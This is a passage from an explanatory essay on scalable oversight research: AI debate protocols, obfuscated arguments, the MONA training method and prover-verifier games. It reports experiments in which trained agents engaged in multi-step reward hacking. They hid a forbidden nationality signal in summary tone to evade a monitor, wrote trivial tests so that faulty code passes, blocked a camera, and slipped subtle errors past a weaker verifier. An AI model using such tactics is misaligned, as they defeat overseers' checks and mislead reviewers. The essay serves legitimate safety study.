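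Under the same ideal conditions, the judge has very little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which a claimant writes down the result of every elementary operation in a calculation, and a challenger then points to one operation. The judge reads that operation's location, claimed result and two inputs. For a calculation with a billion operations, this comes to 33 bits, 30 of which give the location.

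### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people debated questions, many of them about physics, in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop most of them. For example, a debater could make a vague statement and later claim it meant whatever was convenient. The new rules prevented this by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that hadn't seen how the debate went.

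Researchers studying debate had no remedy for what they called *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments that both debaters know to be wrong, although neither can say where the error is.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A standard test quickly shows that it is the product of smaller numbers, without revealing which ones. A dishonest debater could still claim that it is prime by splitting the possible factors into two ranges and saying that neither range contains one. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false but can only guess which, because finding out would mean making progress on factoring the number, which is far too hard. If the dishonest debater splits the disputed range again in each round, an honest debater that guesses has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false statement every time for ten rounds.

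In the debate about 1,001, by contrast, the challenger could test any number for itself, so it always knew where to point.

Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument, because factoring is a well-known hard problem. But they could construct similar arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. A debater defending a wrong answer picks a supporting claim that sounds reasonable and has about an even chance of being true. It defends that claim the same way, and so on, until it is either defending something true or has collected enough false claims to support almost anything.

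The judge can't easily tell a long, dishonest argument from an honest one, because honest arguments can also be long and a single mistake can ruin them. In both cases, one debater says the argument probably has no flaw, the other says it probably has one, and almost every step the judge checks is correct.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can support an argument only if it is short enough to search for a flaw or stays correct unless it contains many flaws. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, checking 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. If the conclusion fails only when 100 of the steps are wrong, the same 20 checks have an 88% chance of finding at least one.

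They believed that many important decisions don't rest on either kind. An expert may be 90% sure of something from long experience but unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check. A superhuman planner might likewise be right about a plan for reasons it can't turn into checkable steps, and an adversarial planner could exploit this by offering an obfuscated argument instead.

### Changing the rules of debate

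Later protocols try to stop obfuscated arguments from winning. Each depends on a condition that some sound arguments don't meet.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require the claimant to write out its full argument in steps a person could check, and the challenger to pick one step to dispute. In one example, the claimant is an AI system reviewing published studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. When it leaves out a study as flawed, it must predict how likely a person is to agree, say 75%. If the challenger objects, human raters judge that one study, and the claimant wins if about three-quarters of them agree it is flawed.

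An honest debater can win under these rules with little more computing power than it needs to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited power. But the full argument has to be short enough to write out. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a version of the argument that people can judge may be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own calculation is short.

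The result also must not change too much when people's judgments change slightly. The number of judgments needed grows with the square of this sensitivity. Even when the result shifts no more than the judgments do, the procedure in the proof requires millions of ratings of the disputed step. The theorem therefore shows how the number of judgments grows, but it does not give a hospital a procedure it could follow.

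In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) have the claimant split its argument into parts and the challenger estimate how likely each part is to be true. The claimant then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They split that part again and repeat the process until a person judges the last piece. The claimant gains more the further off an estimate was, and loses if it names the wrong direction. This method drops the requirement to write everything out and no longer relies on the challenger to find the flaw.

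Suppose the claimant's argument has ten parts, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The challenger rates each part 90% likely to be true. Whichever part the claimant picks is probably true, so the estimate is only 10 percentage points off and the claimant gains little. If the claimant hides a flaw the same way in the next round, the estimate will be off by only about one point. An honest claimant does better because it knows that each part is true. It can keep saying that the estimates are too low while the stakes rise each round, and at the end a person confirms that it was right.

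Similarly, a code reviewer who can't find a bug in a large program may still have a good idea of where bugs are likely, and can ask for more tests there.

An honest claimant can count on winning only if it can answer every question its argument raises and the argument is *stable*, meaning that a small chance of error in each part leads to only a small chance that the conclusion is wrong. If every available argument is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim, even if it is true. The original definition of stability was mistaken and left an error in the main theorem. Three members of the team found the error and corrected it in a July 2026 revision.

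The protocol protects against false claims on average over many questions, so the challenger could still lose on a few. That may be good enough for a fallible planner, but an adversarial planner would look for those questions.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee that covers every question individually. In its protocol, the challenger either disputes one part of the argument or objects that the whole argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose the claimant says that a statistical method is sound because most of the 99 published papers on it support it, and that 66 do. If most don't, at most 49 papers support the method, so at least 17 of the 66 don't. A challenger that picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding a paper that doesn't support the method, and about a 99.7% chance if it tries 20.

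If the claimant had said that 50 of the 99 papers support the method, a single mistake would eliminate the majority, and the challenger might have to check all 50 to find it. The challenger can object that such an argument is too sensitive, and the claimant then loses even if all 50 papers do support the method.

The number of debates needed rises quickly with the number of layers in an argument. If the challenger has a one in four chance of choosing a false part at each layer, it would follow the lie through five layers about once in 1,024 debates, so the two systems would have to repeat the debate thousands of times. That is still much less work than checking the 9.5 billion pieces at the bottom of an argument that splits into 99 parts five times. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking separate questions and getting answers.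 Any large improvement would require knowing more about how people judge.

These conditions are a problem for many plans, which work only if every step does. The claim that all 200 steps of the hospital rebuild will work is as sensitive as a claim can be, since one failure makes it false. An honest planner could reduce the sensitivity by building in slack, as good engineers do, for example by keeping each old server running until its replacement has worked for a month. But some plans, such as releasing gene-drive mosquitoes on the African mainland, offer no second chance.

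### When the person makes mistakes

People also misjudge simple steps. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person who checks an AI system's claim a little at a time and rejects it as soon as a check fails. Each further check gives the person another chance to reject a false claim, but also another chance to reject a true one by mistake.

One of their examples is an organizer checking a conference schedule against the requirements of speakers and rooms. Suppose there are 200 requirements and she makes 50 checks, each on a requirement picked at random from all 200, with a 1% chance of wrongly finding a problem each time. She would reject about 39% of good schedules by mistake. If a schedule broke one requirement, she would have only about a 22% chance of checking it. Small checks are worth the trouble only if they are much easier to get right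 than one large check. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdicts were unreliable.

If a challenger points to the right requirement, the person checking doesn't need luck, because she has only one thing to check. But this works only if the challenger can find that requirement.

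### Experiments with people and with weaker models

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate on 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know much about, including the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the subject.

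The researchers compared debate with advice from a single AI system that argued for one answer, and also tried AI models as judges.

| Who judged | What they read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |
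| Gemma 3 4B, a small open model | Debate | 72% | 48% |

People clearly improved after reading a debate but not after hearing one adviser. Still, 57.6% accuracy is modest, since guessing would be right half the time. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy here than it was among the programmers who missed silent faults. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments combined, judgments made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgments.

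Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved, Claude Sonnet 4 did worse by an amount that could have been chance, and Gemma did much worse. Most of these models already knew the answer, so they had less to gain. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the subject, it chose correctly 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after. It may have been following its instructions rather than being hard to persuade. Adding more AI judges didn't help either. In panels of copies of one model, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong switched to the right one.

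The experiment tested whether hearing both sides helps, which is only part of how debate is supposed to work. The debates were short arguments about facts, and nobody narrowed them down to one step that the judge could check directly. The experiment therefore provides less evidence about the theory than its title might suggest.

Debaters can also work together to find the premise or step they disagree on. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two AI systems that could change their positions along the way. On expert-level test questions, weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate. But if both systems settle on the same wrong answer, the judge will usually accept it. Jiang and colleagues assume that both systems are trying to be right, so their method suits a fallible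 planner but offers little protection against an adversarial one.

### Debate as a way to train AI systems

Developers may use debate mostly for training, where a judge's verdicts become rewards. The main danger is rewarding wrong answers, as in an experiment where training on human approval made a model better at misleading people. Elasky and colleagues measured how well weaker AI judges labeled stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. On three of five pairs of models, adding a critic raised a combined score for recognizing both right and wrong answers by 7–16 points, compared with letting the stronger model argue alone. It also cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7–10 points. A single criticism gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference. Debate didn't help on the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the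 judge.

Carro and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, describe two other teams that went further and trained models through debate. Wells and colleagues used a weaker AI judge and got better mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that debate led to less *reward hacking* than standard training on an AI system's ratings. Reward hacking means scoring well on the training measure without doing what the measure stands for.

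A few wrong verdicts from a judge could do a lot of damage in training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) constructs learning problems that a system can master after d mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge is wrong k times, the system's mistakes grow in proportion to d × k. In ordinary learning from labeled examples, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes in the long run. These problems are worst cases built for a proof, and the damage may be smaller in practical training.

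A judge who reaches the correct verdict may also have learned things the question didn't call for. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that there are usually many accurate ways to win an argument. A debater can choose which true things to mention, in what order and with what emphasis. For example, a planner might win approval for a sound hospital plan while always picking true examples that make one software supplier look better than its rivals.

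Holland and colleagues studied a mathematical model of doubly-efficient debate, without human participants. The protocol accepts slightly inaccurate estimates, so a debater can shift each one in a chosen direction. The shifts are too small to make the debater lose, but the information they convey about some other matter grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Checking recent rounds together for a consistent slant reduces the effect but gives the judge more work.

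### When every step is fine and the plan is not

Barnes and Christiano had already run into a cruder form of this problem in 2020, in which every claim was correct but the claims together misled the judge. They added a question to each round, asking which answer the claims supported when taken together. An honest debater could then dispute the overall impression even when it couldn't fault any single claim.

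Plans have the same weakness because they can have *emergent effects*, which are consequences of the whole plan that no single step shows. A reviewer who checks one step at a time can miss them however careful she is.

A person checking each step will probably miss some ordinary faults too. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, each with one fault, and she has a 1% chance of missing each fault. The chance that she misses at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The steps might also affect each other, and there are 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs to check. At a minute per pair, that would take more than 80 hours, and there are 161,700 groups of three steps.

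Checking pairs may not be enough. Suppose a planner proposes three ways for a hospital pharmacy to save money on an antibiotic:

- Keep 10 days' supply instead of 14.
- Order once a week instead of every day.
- Use a cheaper supplier that delivers in five days instead of two.

Each order refills the shelf to its full level. To avoid running out, that supply has to last until the next order is placed and delivered.

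| Changes approved | Supply lasts | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 days | 3 days |
| Smaller supply | 10 days | 3 days |
| Weekly orders | 14 days | 9 days |
| Cheaper supplier | 14 days | 6 days |
| Smaller supply and weekly orders | 10 days | 9 days |
| Smaller supply and cheaper supplier | 10 days | 6 days |
| Weekly orders and cheaper supplier | 14 days | 12 days |
| All three | 10 days | 12 days |

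Each of the three changes is safe alone, and so is every pair, but with all three the pharmacy can run out of the antibiotic for two days. Three reviewers who each approved one change could all be right about their own step and still have approved a harmful plan.

Forecasts can go wrong in the same way. Irving and colleagues warned that a dishonest debater could describe a chain of chance events in which each step is plausible but the whole is very unlikely. Suppose a plan's timetable depends on 30 independent events going well, each with an even chance. A reviewer would have no reason to object to any one of them, but the chance that all 30 go well is about one in a billion. Irving and colleagues had no general solution. An honest debater could sometimes respond with an equally plausible chain that ends very differently, but a dishonest debater could use the same tactic to cast doubt on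 a fair forecast.

Reviewers can catch some of these effects by setting limits on totals. A rule that the antibiotic supply must always outlast the longest wait would stop the pharmacy plan, and a reviewer could apply it without reading the reasons for any step. Limits work for things that add up, such as money, time, electrical load or the number of people exposed to a risk, but only if someone thought to track the total.

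Reviewers can also check the interfaces between steps if the plan lists what each step relies on and what it changes. The entry for the weekly-order step would say that it needs enough stock to last seven days plus the delivery time, so anyone who later changed the stock or the supplier would see the conflict. Interfaces also reduce the number of pairs of steps to check. If a planner groups 100 steps into ten units of ten that affect one another only in declared ways, a reviewer has 450 pairs to check inside the units and 45 between them, instead of 4,950. But this method can miss connections that nobody has declared, such as the forgotten allergy script in the hospital rebuild.

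Finally, someone can review the whole plan after others have approved its parts. A person who knew the pharmacy well might notice that all three changes reduce the same margin. If the plan is long, though, checking all of it is still too much for one person, and the reviewer may read only summaries, as the developers who supervised coding agents often did.

An AI challenger could search the combinations instead, which seems to be the most useful role for debate in checking plans. If it names the three changes and gives the figures of 10 and 12 days, the manager can confirm the shortage in a minute. But the challenger still has to find the combination. An adversarial planner that knew which totals the reviewers tracked could also keep each one just under its limit and cause harm that none of those totals measured.

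## Loan decisions approved one step at a time

Reviewers would have less need to catch harmful combinations of steps if the planner were not rewarded for arranging them. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried to train a language model this way on loan applications decided in two steps. Ordinary training taught the model to pass a forbidden signal from the first step to the second, but their method did not.

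MONA stands for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because training scores each step without counting what happens later. The approval is non-myopic because a reviewer looks ahead and says whether she expects the step to help.

### How later success rewards earlier steps

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent that acts in several steps to maximize total future reward, so each step gets credit for the rewards that follow it. A chess program rewarded only for winning can learn to give up a pawn on move 10 because it wins more often when it does, even if nobody understands why the sacrifice works. But the same mechanism rewards an early step that makes later cheating possible.

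MONA changes what counts toward a step:

credit under ordinary training = the step's own reward + all later rewards

credit under MONA = the step's own reward + the reviewer's approval

Farquhar and colleagues use the term *multi-step reward hacking* for cheating that needs at least two steps working together. They consider it harder to detect than a single bad action, partly because early steps can undermine the checks on later ones.

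### The Welsh and English applicants

The researchers invented the loan applications, so they knew the right answer to each one. Every applicant wanted $5,000. The researchers first set the answer to "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed a random 30% of the answers. Finally, they made applicants Welsh if the final answer was "accept" and English if it was "reject". Comparing income with expenses therefore gave the right answer 70% of the time, while nationality always gave it.

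The researchers wanted the agent to ignore nationality. In the first step, the agent read a loan application and summarized the relevant factors. In the second, it saw only its summary and answered "accept" or "reject". It gained 1 point for a right decision and lost 1 point for a wrong one. Another language model, the monitor, rated how much each summary alluded to nationality on a scale from 0 to 10, and the agent lost 0.1 points for each point of that rating.

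An agent that used only cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision, and one that used nationality could average 1. The table shows the credit that three possible summaries would get under each kind of training, assuming the second step makes the best use of them. The monitor's rating serves as the reviewer's approval.

| Summary | Monitor's penalty | Average decision score | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
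|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Openly recommends using nationality | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Hints at nationality without alerting the monitor | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ordinary training favors the hint over the neutral summary. Under MONA, the hint earns no more than the summary, even though both methods use the same rewards and the monitor can't see the hint in either case.

The results matched this reasoning. The agent with ordinary training scored close to the maximum, and the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, the best possible without using nationality, and didn't trigger the monitor either.

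The ordinary agent conveyed its hints through the tone of its summaries. One application came from a 38-year-old Welsh teacher with a master's degree, an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English" and had the agent summarize the application again.

| Factor | Summary for the Welsh applicant | Summary for the English applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income and expenses | "very low debt-to-income ratio" | "very little disposable income", a margin that needs careful thought |
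| Size of the loan | Small compared with her income | A small fraction of her income, but still significant |
| Teaching job | Generally a stable profession | Reasonably stable, but someone should verify her work history |
| Master's degree | May mean higher earnings | May mean higher earnings, but her stated income already reflects this |

The Welsh summary is misleading, since the applicant's expenses take up more than 99% of her income, but neither summary mentions nationality. A reviewer who read only the English summary would probably think it sensibly cautious. To notice the signal, the reviewer would have to suspect that nationality played a role and then compare the two summaries.

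The researchers made this comparison systematically by changing the nationality on the applications but keeping the original right answers. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's barely changed, which is strong evidence that nationality was driving the ordinary agent's decisions.

They also gave the summaries to an untrained copy of the model and had it make the loan decisions. Early in training, the tone of the ordinary agent's summaries swayed the copy too, as it might sway any reader. Later, the trained agent extracted much more information from its own summaries than the copy did, so the summaries had become something closer to a private code between the two steps.

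The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the secrecy. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality gained the agent points. The agent still only hinted at it. The researchers think the model's earlier training had already made it reluctant to mention nationality, and that this reluctance shaped what it tried. An agent may therefore hide its reasons even when developers don't penalize it for showing them.

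### What the agent has a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general result about these incentives. They draw a diagram with arrows from each action to its effects, and from those effects to later effects and rewards. An agent has a reason to control anything on a path from its action to a reward that training counts for that action.

With ordinary training, an agent has a reason to influence everything that follows its action. While writing a summary, for example, it has a reason to influence the loan decision and its score. A MONA agent has a reason to control only the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward and the reviewer's approval. It has no reason to set up anything for the next step, even if it knows how.

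An AI trained with MONA still has a reason to impress the reviewer at the current step. The models that Wen and colleagues trained on human approval misled people within a single answer, and MONA would not have stopped them. Farquhar and colleagues say that developers would need other methods, such as help for the reviewer, to deal with cheating within one step, though they expect it to be easier to detect than cheating spread over several steps.

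If a planner submits all 200 steps of the hospital rebuild in one document, writing that document counts as a single step under MONA. The planner can choose everything in it to win that one approval, including three pharmacy changes that are harmful only in combination. MONA can help if the planner proposes one change at a time and the reviewer approves each before seeing the next. Even then, three changes might combine badly by accident, because MONA removes a motive for harmful combinations but doesn't detect them.

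Developers also have to decide how much the agent may do in one step. Farquhar and colleagues say that each step should be safely smaller than any action that could do unacceptable harm by itself, which may severely limit a superhuman planner.

The theorem is about what training encourages, so it doesn't guarantee how an agent will behave. Each step toward a disaster might happen to look good to the reviewer. An agent might also have picked up goals that its rewards never encouraged. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah give the example of an agent that reasons about its goals and takes a single step that commits its future selves to them.

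### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In the programming experiment, the agent first wrote ten tests for a task, then wrote code to pass them. A language model checked that each test was valid and correct, but not that the tests covered the whole task. The agent earned points for good tests, and more points for code that passed them.

With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that made the second step easy. When the task was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which was already in order. It then submitted code that returned any list unchanged. The tests were correct, and the code passed them all. The MONA agent used Python's sorting function. It earned less reward during training, but its code did better on tests the agent had never seen.

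One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues suggested reviewing the tests very carefully and no longer reading the code. This experiment shows how that could fail even if every test is right.

The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these tasks for training to improve it. That makes the experiment less realistic. The agent also sometimes cheated within a single step by writing code that listed the expected answer to each test. A penalty for long programs removed the advantage of doing this.

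The camera experiment is a small version of the SmartVault problem. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid and earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the game when it detects a box going in, because the designers want only one box there. But the agent can first block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole.

The researchers varied how many moves ahead the training counted. When the training counted only the current move, as MONA does, the agent pushed one box in and stopped. When it counted enough later moves, the agent learned to block the camera.

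In another version, they began with a neural network that always blocked the camera and then trained it with MONA. The network stopped cheating and learned the intended behavior. This suggests that MONA can remove a habit of cheating as well as prevent one.

### Approval based on what happens next

A reviewer might want to judge a loan summary by trying it out. The researchers tested this by having an untrained copy of the model make a decision from each summary, then using that decision's score as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the summary's tone, which influenced the copy, and the agent resumed cheating.

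MONA had worked by cutting the link between a summary and the score of the later decision, and this kind of approval restored it. Prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, could do the same. If traders noticed the hidden signal, they would correctly bet on a high score, and a reviewer who relied on the market price would reward the signal without knowing it was there.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of approving a step by how much they depend on results. In one of the safest, the reviewer asks whether the step would help her if she had to finish the task herself. This is very restrictive, because she could approve only steps she knew how to follow up. The researchers prefer that she predict how useful the step will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next. At the other extreme, she waits for the real result and bases her approval on it, which amounts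 to ordinary training.

This finding concerns how developers train a planner. Trials are just as useful for deciding whether to approve a plan. The hospital manager can still test new software on one ward before installing it everywhere. But if developers reward the planner based on such trials, it has a reason to propose software that does well on the trial ward, even if it does badly elsewhere.

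Some results may be safe to use. In the comments on the blog post, Rohin Shah, one of the researchers, recommended showing the reviewer of a computer-using agent the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. He thought this would prevent many silly mistakes with little risk.

### What rewarding only foreseeable steps costs

In the loan experiment, the agent scored about 0.6 points less per decision with MONA than without it, and the whole difference came from no longer using nationality. The researchers could be sure of this because they had built the advantage of using nationality into the data. In real work, a reviewer often can't tell whether a step whose purpose she can't see is a cheat or a brilliant idea, and MONA discourages both.

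In the second game of its Go match against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move, now known as move 37, that baffled top players and looked like a blunder. They understood only after the game that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, if not impossible, for an agent trained with MONA to learn such a move. The same would probably apply to the bishop move that prepared AlphaZero's queen sacrifice, if the reviewers were grandmasters who hadn't yet learned why it worked.

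A MONA agent can still become better than its reviewers. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action reflects how well an expert would do from that point on, an agent that maximizes this approval together with its immediate reward will do at least as well as the expert. At each step, the agent picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterward, then chooses again at the next step. It can also work faster than people and explain a new idea well enough for the reviewer to approve it.

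Reviewers don't have to predict perfectly. In the camera experiment, the researchers calculated an ideal approval score for each move and then added random errors. As the errors grew, the agent that counted only the current move failed at the task more often. But even with large errors, the agent could do the task well without blocking the camera if the researchers chose the right number of moves for it to count.

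The researchers could work out how many moves to count because they knew what cheating looked like. The agent was incompetent when they counted too few moves and learned to cheat when they counted too many. They could safely count further ahead in versions of the game where blocking the camera took more boxes, but developers won't usually know how many steps the shortest cheat takes. The errors were also random, whereas people reviewing a real plan may all overlook the same thing.

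In a later study, MONA's performance depended heavily on the quality of approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, first used the original team's released results for a neural network playing the camera game. The network cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. After MONA training with ideal approval, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with scores from a simple model that had learned to predict good behavior and cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

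Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. Too little training may explain the low success rate. It may also explain the absence of cheating, since an agent that fails at nearly everything can't cheat well either. It is still unknown whether learned approval would remain safe with more training.

Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for systems whose cheating people would miss. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought people could still notice most cheating and correct the rewards.

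### Earlier proposals to judge the work instead of the result

The idea behind MONA predates the experiments, as Christiano had proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014. These agents would choose actions for their overseer's approval instead of for the results. In 2022, Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* argued for training AI systems on how they do their work. Ought, which builds an AI research assistant, pointed out that engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go by when they built the James Webb Space Telescope, but expected it to work because they understood its parts and its plan.

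Ought thought trust based on checking each step would be essential for decisions whose results take decades to appear, such as AI policy. If someone asked whether to take iron supplements, for example, a system could define the question, search for studies, discard the weak or irrelevant ones and summarize the rest, and people could check each stage. Ought also worried that developers would abandon such methods, because training a whole system on the final result nearly always improves the score they are tracking.

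OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes a model that solved mathematics problems better when it was rewarded for each correct step of reasoning, not just for the final answer. But rewarding steps isn't enough to get the benefit of MONA. The ordinary agent in the loan experiment also received a reward from the monitor for its first step, the summary, and it learned to cheat because training still credited the summary with the reward for the final decision.

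### Objections to short-sighted training

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher whom Farquhar and colleagues cite, argued against short-sighted training in 2020, mainly because it requires reviewers to predict things they could observe. For example, they would have to judge a speech from the draft instead of the audience's reaction. He thought the reviewer would need to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a wide margin, and that training AlphaGo this way would have delayed it by years or decades.

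Ngo also doubted that the method was safer. He showed that, for any set of approval scores, developers could construct rewards that make ordinary training favor the same behavior. They would subtract the best approval available at the next step from each step's approval, so the agent would gain nothing by steering toward states with high approval. An agent may still learn to plan far ahead to please the reviewer if she approves of steps that serve a long plan.

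He added that a plan could manipulate the reviewer even if she only imagines it. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda in favor of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the reviewer has to predict the rest. If she predicts it in enough detail to know whether the book will sell, the propaganda may influence her too.

Shah replied that people are better at judging whether an action seems sensible than at designing rewards that never backfire. He gave the example of a program in a boat-racing game that learned to go in circles because its rewards favored it. A person approving each move would have objected. He agreed that short-sighted training can produce a system that thinks far ahead, but he expected small mistakes in approval to be much less likely to encourage a catastrophe than small mistakes in rewards. He also thought methods such as debate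 could give the reviewer enough AI help to make her more capable than the agent she was training. Shah thought their main disagreement was whether people can judge an action other than by estimating how good its consequences will be, and Ngo broadly agreed that it was.

The loan experiment is a partial answer to Ngo's doubt about safety, because the two agents received identical rewards and only the one with ordinary training cheated. It gives little evidence about whether reviewers can see far enough ahead, because the monitor only had to notice references to nationality, which takes no foresight.

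In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Steven Byrnes (2023) agreed that such training solves a narrow but real problem. Without the training, an agent might gain a little power without anyone noticing, earn a reward for the result and gradually become bolder. But he suspected that an agent trained this way couldn't get anything significant done.

He compared it to an employee who believes that the world will end just before she sends each email, and that her boss will then judge whether sending it would have been a good idea. She doesn't care whether anyone replies. Suppose she is designing an airplane and proposes asking a bolt supplier how the factory tempers its steel. The project may need exactly this information, but her boss would have to pick her question out from thousands of similar ones, which might require redoing much of the work that led to it.

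Requests for information are especially hard to judge. If an agent asks to buy a $225 document on laser safety, saying it is unsure of a rule, the reviewer can't easily tell whether the agent already knows the answer. She can reward only requests that seem useful to her, which may not be the ones that would reduce the agent's uncertainty.

Byrnes also expected a capable agent to develop lasting goals of its own. It might act on them in ways that were approved throughout training, and take harmful actions only later, in a situation unlike any it had met. He thought developers would have to look inside the system and change its motives directly, and that short-sighted training wouldn't make this easier. He warned that his view assumed future systems would learn roughly as human brains do, and might not hold for language models.

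Shah replied that in simpler jobs, a reviewer can correct a careless approval on the next step. If she approves a click on the wrong link while an agent is booking a restaurant, for example, she can then approve going back. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. He also suggested letting the agent take perhaps 100 such actions per step, so that the reviewer judges larger pieces of work. Another commenter proposed that AI systems debate which of two next steps is better, and that reviewers prefer several steps they can follow to one large step they can't.

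These suggestions help less with the airplane, because the reviewer still doesn't know what the agent learned along the way. She could ask it to explain, but the agent has a reason to give the explanation she will like best. Both of the original experiments with language models had only two steps, and the core team has since moved on to other work, so Byrnes's objection about long projects remains untested in that work.

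## Work written so that a weaker checker can follow it

A reviewer needs a planner to explain its steps in a way she can check, but the planner may have learned only to write explanations she likes. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried training a model to write for a weaker checker. They used school mathematics problems, for which they already knew all the right answers.

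### A game with right and wrong solutions

In one of their problems, Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45.

A strong model, the *prover*, writes a solution, and a much weaker model, the *verifier*, scores how likely it is to be right. In the main experiment, OpenAI had used about a thousandth as much computing power for the verifier's original training as for the prover's. The researchers told the prover to be helpful on some problems and sneaky on others. They rewarded it for solutions that the verifier scored highly, provided the solutions were correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role.

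In each round of training, the verifier first learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and then the prover, in both of its roles, learns to convince that verifier. The researchers add the prover's latest tricks to the verifier's training data for the next round, so the prover has to find new ones.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky prover's tricks changed. In the first round, it correctly worked out that Shawna was 9, then wrote that 5 × 9 was 36. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic in that solution is correct, so a reader who checked only the calculations would accept it.

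Kirchner and colleagues wanted the game to produce two properties. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even one written to fool it.

In practice, the researchers looked for approximate versions of both. Their definition of soundness also covers only provers of the same kind as the helpful one, which is reasonable if reviewers know what kind of system wrote the work. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the check must hold against any prover, including one that adapts to the person's questions.

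### The legibility tax

The researchers also trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became "largely unintelligible" even when the answers were right. Training with the verifier kept the solutions readable, but the model got fewer problems right, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the checkable model and 80% for the one trained only to be right.

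They then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. The contractors made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from answer-only training as on solutions from a less heavily trained model. With the helpful prover's solutions, the contractors became faster and more accurate each round. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as they had judged the untrained model's, although the trained model solved many more problems.

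The wrong solutions in this test were the helpful prover's own mistakes, so the result is about a planner that makes mistakes. The evidence about a planner that tries to mislead its checkers is weaker and less encouraging. In an earlier pilot, ten people judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness or practice may have affected this result, because the participants saw the rounds in order over a month.

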